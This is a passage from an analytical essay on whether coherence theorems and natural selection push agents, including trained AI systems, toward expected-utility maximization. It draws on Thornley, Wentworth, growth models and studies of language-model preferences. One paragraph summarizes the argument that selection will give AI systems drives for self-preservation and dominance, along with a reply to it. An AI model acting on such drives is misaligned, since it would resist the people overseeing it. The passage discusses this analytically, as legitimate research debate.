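He goes through the theorems people cite. The von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage theorems link a set of axioms to a utility function and do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments, which describe bets that together guarantee a loss, restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, and Yudkowsky takes it to be the real argument for expected utility. But as Thornley points out, it assumes that preferences are complete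 and transitive.

Thornley doubts completeness more than any other axiom. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

A trader could try to exploit the gap in her preferences by offering her the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. She has no preference against either trade, but together they would lose her a dollar. Thornley replies that she can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She will then refuse the egg minus a dollar because she has already given up the egg. If she knows which trades are coming and can plan for them, the policy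 protects her from every such exploitation of incomplete preferences and never requires her to act against a preference. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has offered similar arguments for the other axioms, but they assume completeness.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a coherence theorem. Yudkowsky uses the term for a large family of results, each linking the absence of some kind of self-defeating behavior to some kind of consistency. He also says that his own demonstrations are not proofs. But Thornley is right that such results do not together establish expected-utility maximization if each one either omits or assumes completeness.

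His policy protects an agent from traders but not from natural selection. Suppose an animal can live in a cave or a berry patch and would average two offspring in either, until a few more berries raise the patch's average to 2.02. An animal with a preferential gap still chooses between them at random, so it averages 2.01. This breaks no rule about options it turned down earlier, because it makes only one choice. But after a thousand generations, animals that always choose the berry patch outnumber those that choose at random by about 140 to one.

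Selection closes the gap because it compares every pair of options on one scale. If the options do not affect growth, the gap can last forever. Thornley's objection therefore weakens the argument from exploitation more than the argument from selection. For a trained AI system, the strength of the objection depends on whether training scored the relevant options on a single scale and whether the system met them often enough.

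Wentworth describes another way for preferences to be incomplete. An agent with internal state may behave like a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, and accept a change only if it leaves none of them worse off. No single utility function represents such an agent. He considers this a surprisingly good description of human values, which suggests that he does not expect selection to have made human preferences complete.

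### How far and how fast does selection go?

The growth models calculate which type wins, but selection can favor the best type only if mutation produces it, and the models largely assume that it does. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth notes that most existing theorems concern only which design is best, and he thinks better ones would concern designs that selection can find. If every small change to an excellent design ruins it, neither natural selection nor the step-by-step methods used to train neural networks can reach it.

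Faithful inheritance is another assumption. Suppose a delicate rule produces three offspring per carrier, but 30 percent of them inherit a broken version and leave no descendants. A simpler rule produces only 2.5 offspring, but breaks in only 5 percent of them. The number of carriers then multiplies by 2.1 per generation under the delicate rule and by about 2.4 under the simpler one. If both start with equal numbers, after a hundred generations carriers of the simpler rule outnumber carriers of the delicate one by about 220,000 to one, even though the delicate rule produces more offspring whenever it works.

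Selection also takes time. The next table shows how long a better type takes to grow from one in a million to half of a large population. It also shows the chance that a single new mutant escapes early extinction, if its number of offspring varies randomly in the way population geneticists usually assume.

| Growth advantage per generation | Chance that a single mutant takes hold | Generations from one in a million to half | Years, at 25 per generation |
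|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 145 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,400 | 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 14,000 | 350,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 140,000 | 3.5 million |

A mistake that reduces growth by 1 percent, but arises in only one generation in a hundred, belongs in the bottom row. Humans have not existed long enough to eliminate such a mistake by this route. Their incoherence in Allais's example is therefore weak evidence against the selection argument, since they may rarely have faced choices where it mattered.

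The calculation also assumes that the advantage lasts. A type that starts at one in a million with a 1 percent advantage never becomes the majority if conditions change every thousand generations and reverse that advantage. Wentworth expects selection to favor designs that tolerate small changes in the environment, and these need not be the best designs for any single environment.

When several rules do about equally well, selection may not settle on any of them. *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013), the source of the small-population simulations described earlier, also covers larger populations, in which individuals' attitudes to risk drifted at random because no attitude had much of an advantage. A population can therefore be very good at reproducing and still contain many different attitudes to risk.

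AI development may only partly meet these assumptions. *The Selfish Machine* replies to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. The paper compares AI development to domestication, and argues that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as agents with foresight direct more of it. A developer can introduce a design that no series of small, successful steps would reach, and can discard a successful system for reasons unrelated to how fast it spreads. Strong pressure can thus produce results faster than natural selection does, but the results depend on what developers reward.

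### Does the agent contain the function it maximizes?

Even perfectly coherent behavior would not show that an agent represents a utility function. If Yudkowsky's hospital administrator accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option above $600,000, with none available in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. Yudkowsky points out that he may have neither number in mind. Perhaps he finds it offensive to put a price on life, and just rearranges the budget until he can't save anyone else.

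The growth models cannot distinguish these possibilities either, although an inherited utility function copes better than fixed responses when the environment changes.

Wentworth thinks that selection will produce internal goals and models of the world if the environment is complex enough. One of his reasons is that an agent may learn relevant facts only at the moment of choice. If the best response depends on twenty such yes-or-no facts, a complete list of responses needs over a million entries, so it may be easier to select an agent that works out the answer itself.

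Another of Wentworth's reasons is that simulated evolution has produced systems with separate parts when their tasks varied in separable ways. An agent might similarly develop one part for its goals and another for its beliefs. But he knew of no general theorem showing that this happens, and presented it as a promising topic for research. An agent that searches for good actions need not search for the ones that make its type grow, just as people look for food without thinking of their descendants.

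### Copies of one trained policy

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies the growth models to AI. It considers many running copies of one policy, the rule that determines how an AI system acts. In each generation, all the copies meet the same situation, which rewards one of two objectives, labeled task and conduct. A copy that acts on the rewarded objective produces *m* further copies, and the others produce none. Running more copies does not spread the risk, because the lineage ends if every copy in a generation acts on the wrong objective.

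This has the same form as the weather example in which the wrong action left no offspring, so the best policy matches the probabilities. If situations reward the task 90 percent of the time, each copy should pursue it with probability 0.9. The lineage then multiplies by about 0.72*m* per generation in the long run. A policy that always pursues the task dies out after ten generations on average, even though each of its copies has the highest chance of being rewarded.

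*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) similarly treats correlated AI failures as a shared risk and notes that mixing helps only if individuals of the same type act differently. Copies that shared their random numbers would lose this benefit.

These results assume that copies multiply according to their success. Reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI systems by reward, usually adjusts one policy to raise its average reward across attempts. A failed attempt lowers that average but does not shrink the rewards from later attempts. Training therefore favors the highest expected reward, as with private risk, and gives no reason to hedge. The multiplying model may better describe how users and companies keep, copy and abandon whole families of systems.

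### Coherence measured in language models

How coherent language models' choices appear depends on the test. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to models' choices between pairs of outcomes and concluded that the models have coherent value systems. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four subjects. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of new choices on average, but there was a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found inconsistencies in every model and dataset it tested that no single ranking with independent random errors could explain. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), circular preferences were rare, but the presence of other options affected choices, and some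 models strongly favored options in a particular position. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) instead measures the share of a model's errors that comes from inconsistency rather than consistent bias, and reports that its relation to capability depends on task difficulty. None of these studies tests the growth models directly, because none compares policies that multiplied under private risk with policies that multiplied under shared risk. A model could have learned consistent preferences from human writing, or have inconsistent ones because its training never penalized the inconsistency.
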